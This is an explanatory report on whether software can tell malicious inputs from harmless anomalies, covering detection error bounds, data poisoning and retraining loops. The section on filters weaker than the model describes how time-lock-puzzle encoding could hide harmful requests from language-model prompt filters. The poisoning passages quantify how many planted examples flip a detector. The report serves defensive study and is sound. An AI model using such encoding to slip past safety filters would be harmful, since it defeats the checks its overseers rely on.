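# Telling malicious inputs from merely unusual ones in machine learning, and the state of detection standards

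## Unusual inputs, malicious inputs and the origin of the problem

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples are called training data, and the result of training is called a model. A model might be a spam filter built from a few million sorted emails or a chatbot built from a large part of the public web. Because a model's behaviour depends on data, attackers can try to make it fail by sending it inputs designed to mislead it or by slipping material into its training data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

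Many strange-looking inputs are harmless, which complicates the obvious defence of watching for them. A customer may write in a language that hardly occurs in the filter's training data, a camera lens may fog up, or a new product name may turn up in thousands of messages on the same morning. A benign anomaly is an input that is unlike most of what the model has processed and is sent without intent to harm. A malicious input is one that somebody sends to make the system fail or do harm, whether or not it looks unusual. This report examines how far software can tell the two apart and whether defenders have any agreed way of doing it.

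### Three claims from Microsoft

Security engineers at Microsoft described the problem in *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, a paper dated December 2018 that the company announced on 7 February 2019. The paper set out five engineering challenges, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) lists in a review of Microsoft's guidance. The third is to tell malicious input from unexpected "black swans", rare events that nobody planned for.

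Microsoft made two of the three claims in the announcement, presenting them as "early findings". The first is that machine learning models are "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data". The second is that over time "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data", if there are enough malicious data points and the data keeps the correct structure and format. The company added that attackers can meet those conditions without breaking into anything, because much training data comes from public collections that anyone can contribute to.

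The third claim came in November 2019, in guidance on threat modelling, the practice of listing, before a product ships, the ways someone could attack it. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning "because of the lack of standard detections and mitigations in this space" and because models are often trained on unvetted public data.

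Microsoft published no measurements with the announcement, and Microsoft (2024) describes the paper's contents as "some early thinking" on its current download page. The claims are the judgements of engineers who had products to defend, which is a reason both to take them seriously and to check them. In the first claim, "models" could mean only the working model, which in most cases nobody trained to recognise hostile inputs, or it could include a separate detector placed in front of it. The claim seems to cover training examples as well as the inputs that a finished model receives, because the remark about public training data comes directly after it.

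The third claim is narrower than it sounds out of context. It concerns poisoning, and the same guidance lists several countermeasures, including daily checks on the distribution of training data and a test that rejects training examples if they make the model worse. The engineers lacked a standard. Andrew Marshall, who wrote the announcement, said in Microsoft's podcast interview *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020) that detections were "very primitive, if they exist at all" and that mitigations were "very bespoke", so each service had to design its own. He wanted protections that are on by default, like those that the programming environment Visual Studio compiles into a program without the programmer having to know about them. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), also at Microsoft, instead asked in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for detection rules in a common written format,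 like Sigma in ordinary computer security, so that analysts elsewhere could reuse what one analyst had found. A field could have the shared format and still lack the built-in protection, so whether the third claim holds depends partly on which of the two a reader has in mind.

### Unusualness and malice

Unusualness is a relation between an input and a body of past data. An email in Finnish is odd at a dental practice in Texas and routine at one in Helsinki, and if the Texan practice takes on enough Finnish patients the oddity wears off. Malice is a fact about the sender's purpose, and no change in the recipient's records alters it. The two properties can therefore occur in any combination. For the spam filter of a small firm, they might look like this:

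| | Benign | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Usual** | A supplier's monthly invoice | A copy of that invoice with a thief's bank account number in it |
| **Unusual** | A first enquiry from abroad, in a language the firm has never received | A block of scrambled characters around a link to a password-stealing page |

A filter that flags unusual inputs correctly handles the real invoice and the scrambled message, but it stops the foreign customer and lets the thief through. The forged invoice differs from the real one in a few digits, and an honest email would differ from earlier ones in the same place if the supplier had changed banks. With a chatbot, malicious and harmless inputs can be identical. A parent and a poisoner can ask, word for word, which two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, and any program that scores the text alone must give both questions the same score.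 If anything distinguishes them, it is information outside the text, in the account's history, the rest of the conversation, or the provenance of the data, meaning the record of where it came from and who has changed it.

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures by whether an adversary caused them. Image noise can fall into either category, though the pixels could be much the same. An attacker who adds noise to an X-ray to change the model's verdict from normal to abnormal causes an intentional failure. A model's general inability to cope with noisy images is classed as an unintentional failure, under the heading of common corruptions.

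They also found that in seven of their eleven kinds of attack, the attacker breaks no access rules and sends a query or contribution as any user would. A defender would then have only the content to judge by. Shostack + Friends Blog disputed the X-ray case, arguing that putting a tampered scan back into the hospital's image store takes special privileges, and that tampering is a traditional offence. This objection is good for hospitals but weaker for a public chatbot or a spam filter, where an attacker only needs to send an input.

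### How an anomaly detector works

An anomaly detector scores how far an input departs from past data and flags scores beyond a threshold. Microsoft gives an example from its Azure cloud service, a rule that locks an account after X failed logins. X should be low on a developer's machine and high on a busy server, and machine learning can find a suitable X for each.

With invented numbers, the steps go as follows. The detector first learns a profile. Suppose that over ten days the developer's machine records 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 failed logins. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 1. Next it computes a score for each new day, here the number of standard deviations above the mean:

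score(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A day with 12 failures scores 10. If the operators set the threshold at 3, any day with six or more failures raises a flag. Twelve failures score 10 whether somebody is guessing passwords or the developer is back from holiday and an old script is still trying last month's password.

The server averages 200 failures a day with a standard deviation of 20, so its threshold is 260. An attacker who makes 40 guesses on an average day raises the count to 240, which scores 2, and the detector doesn't flag it. The same 40 guesses on an average day at the developer's machine would score 40. The detector therefore misses larger attacks on machines whose daily failure counts vary more, and an attacker who knows this will target those machines.

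Practical detectors usually combine many measurements. The profile may then be a probability distribution p estimated from past data, and the score −log p(x), which is higher for less probable inputs. More measurements can add useful context, such as the time of day or the country of the connection, but the formula still has no term for the sender's intent.

The last step is to act on the flag by blocking the input, setting it aside, alerting a person or passing it to another program. Microsoft's *Improving network security using big data and machine learning* describes a pipeline that picks out rare directories and rare executable files. It reduces some three billion records to about 10,000 a day, which then go to a machine learning tool for further analysis. The pipeline uses rarity only to select records for analysis, without treating rare records as malicious. More than a year before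 the three claims, *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) reported that conventional anomaly detection did not give satisfactory results to analysts who investigate incidents in the cloud, and that the field lacked benchmark datasets for evaluating its models.

Other detectors also compare a score with a threshold, but the score measures something else. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign, and scores how closely a new input resembles each group. It needs attack examples, which Microsoft calls "very hard to find and analyze", and it may miss an attack that resembles none of them. Feature squeezing, one of the methods in the guidance by Marshall and colleagues, runs the model on the original input and on a simplified copy, and flags the input if the two answers differ by more than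 a set amount. This tests how easily the model's answer changes, so a rare input could pass and an ordinary-looking one could fail.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Suppose the small firm receives 1,000 emails in a week, of which 20 are malicious and 980 harmless. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are malicious, is 2%. Twelve of the malicious emails and 49 of the harmless ones look unusual. A detector that flags every unusual email and no others has a detection rate of 12/20, or 60%, and a false positive rate of 49/980, or 5%. About four in five of the 61 emails it flags are harmless. The detector identifies unusual emails perfectly, so all its errors come from using unusualness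 as a stand-in for malice.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter definition of "unusual" might flag 9 malicious emails and 10 harmless ones, for a detection rate of 45% and a false positive rate of about 1%. A looser one might flag 15 and 196, raising the rates to 75% and 20%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate, since a program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

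### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means shaping an input so that a finished model or detector gives the wrong result. A spammer does this by rewording a message until the filter accepts it. Poisoning means placing data in a training set so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Marshall and colleagues give the example of someone who submits antivirus software as malware, so that a system trained on such submissions will flag the antivirus program as malware. Poisoning does not require a large amount of malicious data. In one experiment cited by Siva Kumar and colleagues, researchers added malicious samples, at a poisoning rate of 8%, to medical data used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

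Evasion and poisoning require different kinds of detection. To catch evasion, a detector must judge a single input, often within a fraction of a second, and a mistake affects only that decision. Defenders checking for poisoning can examine the training examples together and with less time pressure, but the harm may not appear until much later, and it stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean data. Poisoning can also affect the detector itself if it learns what is normal from past data, because an attacker who can write to that data can make it treat previously unusual inputs as normal.

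The guidance assumes that poisoned training examples are outliers, which is true of careless poisoning but questionable in general. Marshall and colleagues wrote, "Poisoning injects outlying training samples." If so, data sanitization, the removal of suspect examples before training, is a natural defense. But an attacker can add examples that look like all the others, correctly formatted and individually plausible. These belong in the upper right cell of the table, and an outlier detector has little to work with.

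### Two meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" in the second claim can mislead because it has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means model confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For example, a filter might give 0.97 to "spam" and 0.03 to "not spam". Marshall and colleagues use it in this sense when they ask whether a service returns raw confidence scores, or describe attacks that lower the confidence of a correct classification. "Confidence" can also mean the trust that operators place in a source of data. The two can differ, since a filter can assign 0.99 to its verdict on a message from a source that nobody has checked, while a model trained on carefully kept hospital records can assign only 0.55 to its answer.

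In Microsoft's podcast, Marshall gave his own example of a customer who trained a model on daily trading data for a futures market ("Let's just say it was oil") and relied on it to decide where to drill and how to bet on the price. Attackers compromised one of the data providers. The contaminated data kept arriving over a secure channel, neither the provider nor the customer noticed, and in time it became, in his words, "trusted high confidence garbage". He gave no figures and said it was still not known who had done it. In his account, the customer trusted the feed from the first day, while the amount of bad data in the model grew, as happens in any system that retrains on whatever it accepted the day before. The example supports the claim that poisoning can go unnoticed for a long time, but it is weaker support for the idea that anyone's confidence, the model's or the operators', rose from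 low to high.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give the most general results. A proof that no detector of a certain type can succeed covers even detectors that nobody has built yet, but only under its assumptions, for instance about how much the attacker knows or what share of the data is bad, and real systems may not satisfy them. Experiments use actual models and data instead of these assumptions. They can show that an attack works, but they are much less able to show that a defence works, because a detector that stops every attack in a test may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

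Reports from deployed systems concern real attackers and real costs, but they are a selective sample because unnoticed attacks produce no reports and companies choose what to publish. Surveys record what practitioners know, own and worry about. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and reported in one place that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and in another that 22 of 25 did, excluding three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The larger figure probably counts those three as lacking tools. The sample left out startups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields, mostly in the United States and Europe. Even a perfect sample would show only that organisations had no tools, and good tools could still exist unused in the research literature.

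Benchmarks, standards and laws are the most direct evidence on the third claim, because readers can check whether their texts specify a detection method. The texts don't show whether anyone follows them, or whether following them would stop an attack.

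## Mathematical results on detecting hostile inputs

Microsoft's first claim, that models can barely tell malicious input from harmless but unusual input, described the models of 2018. A theorem can cover models that nobody has built yet, but only under set assumptions about what the detector measures, how much computation it may use and what the attacker may change. Published theorems differ in these assumptions, which is why some make detection look hopeless and others are encouraging.

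### Overlap between harmless and malicious inputs

Suppose harmless inputs follow a probability distribution P and malicious inputs a distribution Q, both over whatever the detector measures. Any detector amounts to a set A of inputs that it flags. Its false positive rate is P(A), and its miss rate, the share of malicious inputs that get through, is 1 − Q(A). The two add up to

P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

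Statisticians call the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take, over all possible sets A, the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input. Hence, for every detector,

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

*Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes (Tulsiani, 2025), gives this proof and a test that reaches the bound exactly. The test flags any input that is at least as probable under Q as under P.

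A small example, again with invented numbers, has a filter that can only sort emails into four kinds:

| Kind of email | Share of harmless emails | Share of malicious emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice | 70% | 40% |
| Ordinary enquiry | 25% | 20% |
| Foreign-language message | 4% | 10% |
| Scrambled text | 1% | 30% |

Foreign-language messages and scrambled text are more common among the malicious emails, so the best test flags both. It flags 40% of the malicious emails and 5% of the harmless ones. The total variation distance is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the false positive and false negative rates add up to 5% + 60% = 65%. No program that uses only the kind of email can achieve a lower total, regardless of its design or training. If the firm tolerates a false positive rate of at most 1%, the bound limits the detection rate to 36%, and flagging only scrambled text achieves 30%.

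Tulsiani also proves the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For any trade-off between the two kinds of error, the best test flags inputs for which the ratio Q(x)/P(x) exceeds some threshold. An anomaly detector that scores inputs by −log P(x) uses only the denominator of that ratio. It ranks inputs correctly if attacks are spread evenly over all possible inputs, as random junk might be. If the attacker copies invoices, Q is large exactly where P is large, and the ranking is wrong. The attacker also controls Q, unlike the symptoms of a disease or the faults of a machine. If the attacker can imitate harmless inputs perfectly, the distance between P and Q falls to 0, and every detector's detection rate equals its false positive rate, as it would if inputs were flagged at random.

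The bound applies only to the measurements in use. Adding a measurement of context, or any other measurement, can never reduce the total variation distance and may increase it. When a parent and a poisoner type the same question about cleaning products, the distance between their texts is 0. If 10% of the parents but 60% of the poisoners ask from an account opened that day, measuring this as well raises the distance to 0.5 and lowers the smallest possible sum of error rates from 100% to 50%.

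Repeated observation of one account helps even more. Tulsiani shows that the error rates of the best test shrink exponentially with the number of independent samples from the same source. Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of sessions from harmless accounts and 40% of sessions from malicious ones. After one session, the rates of false alarms and missed attackers add up to at least 70%. After ten sessions, the best test flags accounts that showed the sign in three or more, and the sum is about 24%; after thirty, it is about 4%. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and that the attacker keeps the same account. An attacker who opens a new account for every query never builds up a history, though a service can make accounts harder to open.

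### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can comfortably satisfy the overlap bound and still be useless to the people who answer its alerts, because harmless inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious, 10,000 are benign anomalies and the rest are ordinary. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious inputs, half of the anomalies and one in a thousand of the ordinary inputs.

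| | Inputs | Share flagged | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Benign anomalies | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 989,900 | 0.1% | 990 |

Of the 6,080 alerts, only 90 are real, or about 1.5%. Yet the detector looks excellent by the usual measures, with a detection rate of 90% and an overall false positive rate of 0.6%. Most of the false alarms come from benign anomalies. Eliminating false alarms on ordinary inputs would raise the share of real alerts only to 1.8%, while eliminating those on benign anomalies would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms, or one for every 11,000 harmless inputs.

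These figures assume that the attacks look unusual. If attackers learn to look normal and the detector catches only 10% of attacks, 10 of some 6,000 alerts are real, or about 0.17%. The number of alerts hardly changes, so the staff who answer them would have little reason to notice that the detector was missing most attacks.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate D and false positive rate F,

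share of alerts that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on F. People tend to overlook this, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the formula to programs that look for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson assumed a site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. If the detector catches every intrusion but has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms.

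Axelsson then compared his requirement with the few published tests of the time. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to what he required, but they caught a much smaller share of new attacks. His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and only one of the studies covered anomaly detectors in his sense. He also pointed out that an intruder who impersonates a user for weeks would leave far more than ten records, which makes detection easier. The arithmetic is valid for other values too, so readers can substitute their own numbers.

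Operators waste effort if they act on every alarm and get no benefit from the detector if they ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both. Another common arrangement, used in Microsoft's pipeline for network records, is to use the detector only to select inputs for a more careful check. If the second check is good, a first stage that raises the share of malicious inputs from 0.01% to 1.5% performs quite well, even though most of its alerts are false.

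### Learning from harmless data alone

The results so far assume that the defender knows both distributions. In practice, defenders often have many harmless examples but few attacks, or none of the kind they will face later, so they must learn the boundary from harmless data. Theorists study this problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a program trains on inputs from one source and must later flag inputs from any other. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when such detection can be learned. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, performs arbitrarily close to the best detector in a chosen family, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

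If the familiar and foreign distributions, P and Q, can be any pair, the task is not learnable except for trivial families of detectors, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a region of inputs contains 10% of the familiar data and 50% of the foreign data. A detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting the region if 1% of incoming inputs are foreign, but by rejecting it if half are. The training sample, however large, contains no foreign inputs and looks the same in both situations, so the algorithm makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one of them. Total variation distance measures the errors that are unavoidable even with full knowledge of P and Q, but a learner with only familiar data may do much worse.

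Fang and colleagues also proved that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee successful learning in OOD detection, even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. VC dimension is a standard measure of how many different patterns a family of detectors can fit, and in ordinary classification a finite value normally guarantees that learning will succeed. When familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, OOD detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The researchers advise designing different detectors for different settings and not expecting one to work everywhere.

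These results are hard to reconcile with practice, where OOD detectors do reasonably well on standard test collections. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suspected that the definition of success was too strict. Uniform learnability requires one sample size large enough for every permitted distribution. They also considered non-uniform learnability, which lets the algorithm keep collecting examples until it has enough for the distribution at hand.

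Separation alone is not enough to meet even the weaker requirement. If a share α of inputs is foreign, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every separated pair. When α is 2%, that bound is 1.96%, compared with the 2% error of a program that accepts everything. Several further assumptions make the task learnable. The easiest to picture is a gap, where every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. An algorithm can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it covers more of the familiar data as examples accumulate. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, one sample size suffices for all cases, so the task is uniformly learnable.

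Limiting how sharply the density of either kind of data can change has a similar effect, provided the two kinds don't overlap. Assuming convexity, meaning that the familiar data fill a shape without dents or holes, helps less. The natural algorithm finds the smallest convex shape containing the training examples and accepts everything inside it. This fails if nearly all the data lie on the rim of a disc, because a polygon with its corners on the rim touches the rim nowhere else. Garov and Chaudhuri rule this case out by requiring the familiar data to have a probability density. The rim then contains none of the data because it has no area, and the task becomes non-uniformly learnable.

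The assumptions are plausible when the foreign inputs come from nature or another camera, but harder to defend when an opponent picks them. An attacker who knows about the gap can send an input closer than τ to a familiar example, where the guarantee no longer applies. Even a perfect OOD detector would not separate malicious inputs from merely unusual ones. If all 100 attacks among the million inputs above were out of distribution, it would flag them together with the 10,000 benign anomalies, and about 1% of its alerts would be attacks.

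### Small changes to ordinary inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers found it very hard to build classifiers that handle these inputs correctly, so many tried to detect them instead, which looked easier. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting them is only a little easier than classifying them correctly.

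A detector in his sense is a classifier that can also answer "reject". Robustness is defined for a given measure of distance between inputs, with e as the largest change the attacker can make. The detector is robust on an input x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. A robust classifier has no reject option and must label every altered version correctly.

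Tramèr proved that any detector that is robust at distance e can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance e/2, on at least as large a share of inputs. The classifier receives a possibly altered input z and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier repeats it. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that input. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

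To see why this works, let x be the original input, on which the detector is robust, and let z be at most e/2 away from x. The search always finds a point, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another point w instead, then w is within e/2 of z and therefore within e of x. At that distance a robust detector either rejects the point or gives the right label, and it did not reject w, so the label is right. Designers of error-correcting codes use the same argument to show that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

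Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at e/2 into a detector that is robust at e by rejecting any input within e/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This detector may, however, reject more unaltered inputs. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of the change it can withstand.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. He worked out what robust classifier each claim implied and compared it with the best one then known. Twelve implied a better classifier than anyone had built, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance. One detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, supposedly withstood changes of size 2.9 on 75% of images. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% accuracy against changes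 of that size. A detector for handwritten digits supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attack could have replaced one digit with another.

Some of the twelve cases are more striking than others. One detector implied 7% accuracy where the best classifier had 5%, and another implied 43% where the best had 36%. A modest improvement could close those gaps. Tramèr's explanation for the larger gaps is that most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks, or adaptive attacks that were too weak. Later researchers broke a number of these detectors.

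The theorem does not prove the twelve claims false, because the classifier it implies has to search all nearby inputs, which may take impossibly long for a neural network. Tramèr still finds the claims implausible, because nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation, and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data is the limit. If someone found a way to gain robustness through computation, a good detector could exist without a practical robust classifier. Defences with mathematical certificates, whose robustness figures can't be inflated by weak attacks, fit the predicted factor of two. One certified detector reached 37% robustness at a given distance, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

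The proof also requires a distance measure under which going directly from x to w is never longer than going through z. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are stickers that cover part of an image, lacks this property, so Tramèr leaves open whether the result extends to patches. The theorem applies even less to an attacker who writes a fraudulent email from scratch, because there is no original input to measure from.

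### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies that run large language models often use a smaller program to filter out users' harmful prompts before they reach the model. The filter has to use less computing power than the model, or it would at least double the computing power needed for each query. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference.

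Their main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of hostile prompts that runs about as fast and a language model that produces harmful output when it receives them. No filter that runs much faster than this model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which one person can make quickly but anyone else needs a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

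The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way to solve it is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first. For example, with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 55 (5 × 11), ten squarings give 16. The maker computes (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 40, keeps the remainder 24, and finds that 2^24 also leaves 16 when divided by 55. With large primes and t in the billions, this shortcut reduces hours of computation to a moment.

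The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle that takes t steps to solve as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts also uses random bits, to choose among plausible next words. The attacker gives that program the prepared string instead of random bits, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the string from the choice of words, solves the puzzle in t steps, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can't run for t steps, so it can't distinguish the string from random bits.

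The text contains the information needed to recognise a hostile prompt, but the filter doesn't have enough time to extract it. A filter with unlimited time could solve every puzzle and would recognise nearly all the hostile prompts. The total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt can therefore be large, so this obstacle is different from overlap.

No ordinary model decodes prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks in cryptography, and cite the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical, in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The theft shows that such flaws can be exploited, but not how often they are. The theorem does rule out a fast filter guaranteed to protect every possible model without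 access to the model's inner workings. It does not rule out a filter that works well with one particular model, filters that read the model's internal state, or filters as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues fairly object that someone must then make sure a slow filter itself works as intended.

Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters but assume more unusual models. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key and only it holds the matching secret key, no filter can pick out the hostile prompts in a practical amount of time. For filters that check the model's answers, Ball and colleagues prove a similar result even when the filter has more computing power than the model. That proof also uses a specially constructed definition of harm, which neither the filter nor the model can evaluate. The result does not rule out filtering answers that people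 can easily recognise as harmful, such as plain instructions for a bomb.

### Classifiers that may abstain

A defender who doesn't try to identify malicious inputs can instead seek a classifier that rarely makes mistakes and declines to answer when it might be wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that such a classifier is possible against an attacker who can send any input, not just small alterations of ordinary inputs. The result holds even if the attacker knows the training data and the classifier.

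To handle hostile inputs, a classifier must be able to abstain, since nobody can predict the labels of inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. It must also have an unlabelled batch of the actual incoming inputs before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise, an attacker can look for a single input that the classifier gets wrong and send it repeatedly. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also describes the unlabelled inputs as provably necessary.

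A simple case shows how the batch helps. Inputs are points on a line, malicious points fill one unknown interval, and all the training examples are harmless. The interval must then lie in one of the gaps between training examples, but the training data doesn't reveal which one. The classifier counts the incoming points in each gap, abstains in any gap with more than, say, five, and labels everything else harmless. Wherever the interval is, the classifier makes at most five mistakes, because it abstains on all the malicious points if there are more than five.

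The general algorithm, called Rejectron, trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for a rival classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many incoming inputs. Since the training data doesn't show which of the two is right, the algorithm abstains wherever they disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more rivals. With high probability, the share of ordinary inputs it rejects plus the share of incoming inputs it gets wrong is at most about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers and n is the number of examples. When training and incoming inputs come from the same distribution, the corresponding figure is about d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the two figures are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable.

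The guarantee limits the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier rejects, but no such limit is possible for incoming inputs in general. The share of incoming inputs it rejects can exceed the share of ordinary inputs it rejects by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. If all incoming inputs are unlike the training data, the classifier may reject all of them.

Rare attacks weaken the guarantee because the error rate is measured over all incoming inputs. In the earlier example, only 0.01% of inputs were malicious, so a classifier could label all 100 attacks harmless and still have an error rate of 0.01%. To rule this out, √(d/n) must be smaller than 0.01%, which requires more than a billion examples when d = 10. The method is therefore better suited to high-volume attacks such as spam than to a few careful intrusions.

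It also assumes that the correct label depends on the input alone and that some classifier in the family gets every label right. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind cases like illegal images, where legality depends only on the picture. The question about cleaning products has no such label unless the input includes something about who is asking. If the best classifier in the family errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below roughly √η, so 1% of unavoidable error can become about 10%. Abstaining also doesn't replace defences against small alterations. The algorithms in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* are not robust to these, though they may abstain on altered inputs that another classifier would get wrong.

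Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. In one test, a simulated spammer found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. Another test had no attacker and mixed lower-case letters with capitals. A version of the algorithm that needs no labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were the spammer's repeats or capitals. The capitals were unusual but harmless, and the algorithm treated them the same way as the attack. When unusual inputs come from people, such as faces of a skin colour that is scarce in the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method and recommend collecting more varied data.

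## Mathematical results on learning from untrusted data

The theorems on detecting hostile inputs assume that the training data contains no malicious examples. When it does, the system may come to trust malicious data over time, as Microsoft says in its second claim. Theorists have analysed versions of this process for simple detectors and classifiers. Their results depend mainly on the share of the data the attacker supplies and whether the attacker controls anything else.

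### The retraining loop

Many systems retrain regularly on their recent inputs because what is normal changes. The labels often come from users or from the model itself. A malicious input can therefore enter the training set as "benign", either because the model accepted it or because someone mislabelled it, as when spammers mark their own mail "not spam". Retraining then makes the model more likely to accept similar inputs, which enter the next training set.

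Suppose a spam filter estimates the probability that a message is benign as the fraction of past examples of the same kind that were labelled benign. The training set has 5 genuine examples of one rare kind, say Finnish messages with a spreadsheet attached, all labelled malicious, so the estimate for that kind is 0. An attacker then adds 45 examples of the same kind labelled benign, which raises the estimate to 45/50, or 90%.

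The attacker may not have to falsify all 45 labels. If the filter labels each new message by majority verdict and retrains immediately, six false labels are enough, since 6 of 11 examples, or 55%, are then labelled benign. The filter labels the next 39 messages benign without any more false labels from the attacker, and its confidence rises from 55% to 90%. After 495 planted messages in total, it reaches 99%. This matches Microsoft's description, if "confidence" means model confidence. Without the first six false labels, however, the loop helps the defender, because the filter labels every new message of this kind malicious with increasing confidence.

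In general, if a region holds k correctly labelled examples, an attacker who wants the filter to be wrong with confidence p must plant

k × p / (1 − p)

examples. For 90% confidence that is nine for each honest example, so a region with 5,000 honest examples would take 45,000. Planting only 45 there would raise the benign share to 0.9%. Rare regions are the cheapest to take over, and the damage there is also the hardest to notice. If one message in 100,000 falls in the region, a filter that gets all of them wrong loses a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. Real models don't keep separate counts for each region. They generalise from similar inputs, so honest examples nearby may offset the planted ones, or the planted ones may do harm beyond their own region.

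### How far an attacker can move a detector

The speed of the loop is easiest to calculate for a simple detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied one that treats each input as a point in space, uses the average of past data as its centre, and accepts any input within a distance r of that centre. Accepted inputs then update the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input that is currently too far from the centre. They always know the detector's state and can add data, but can't change or delete existing data.

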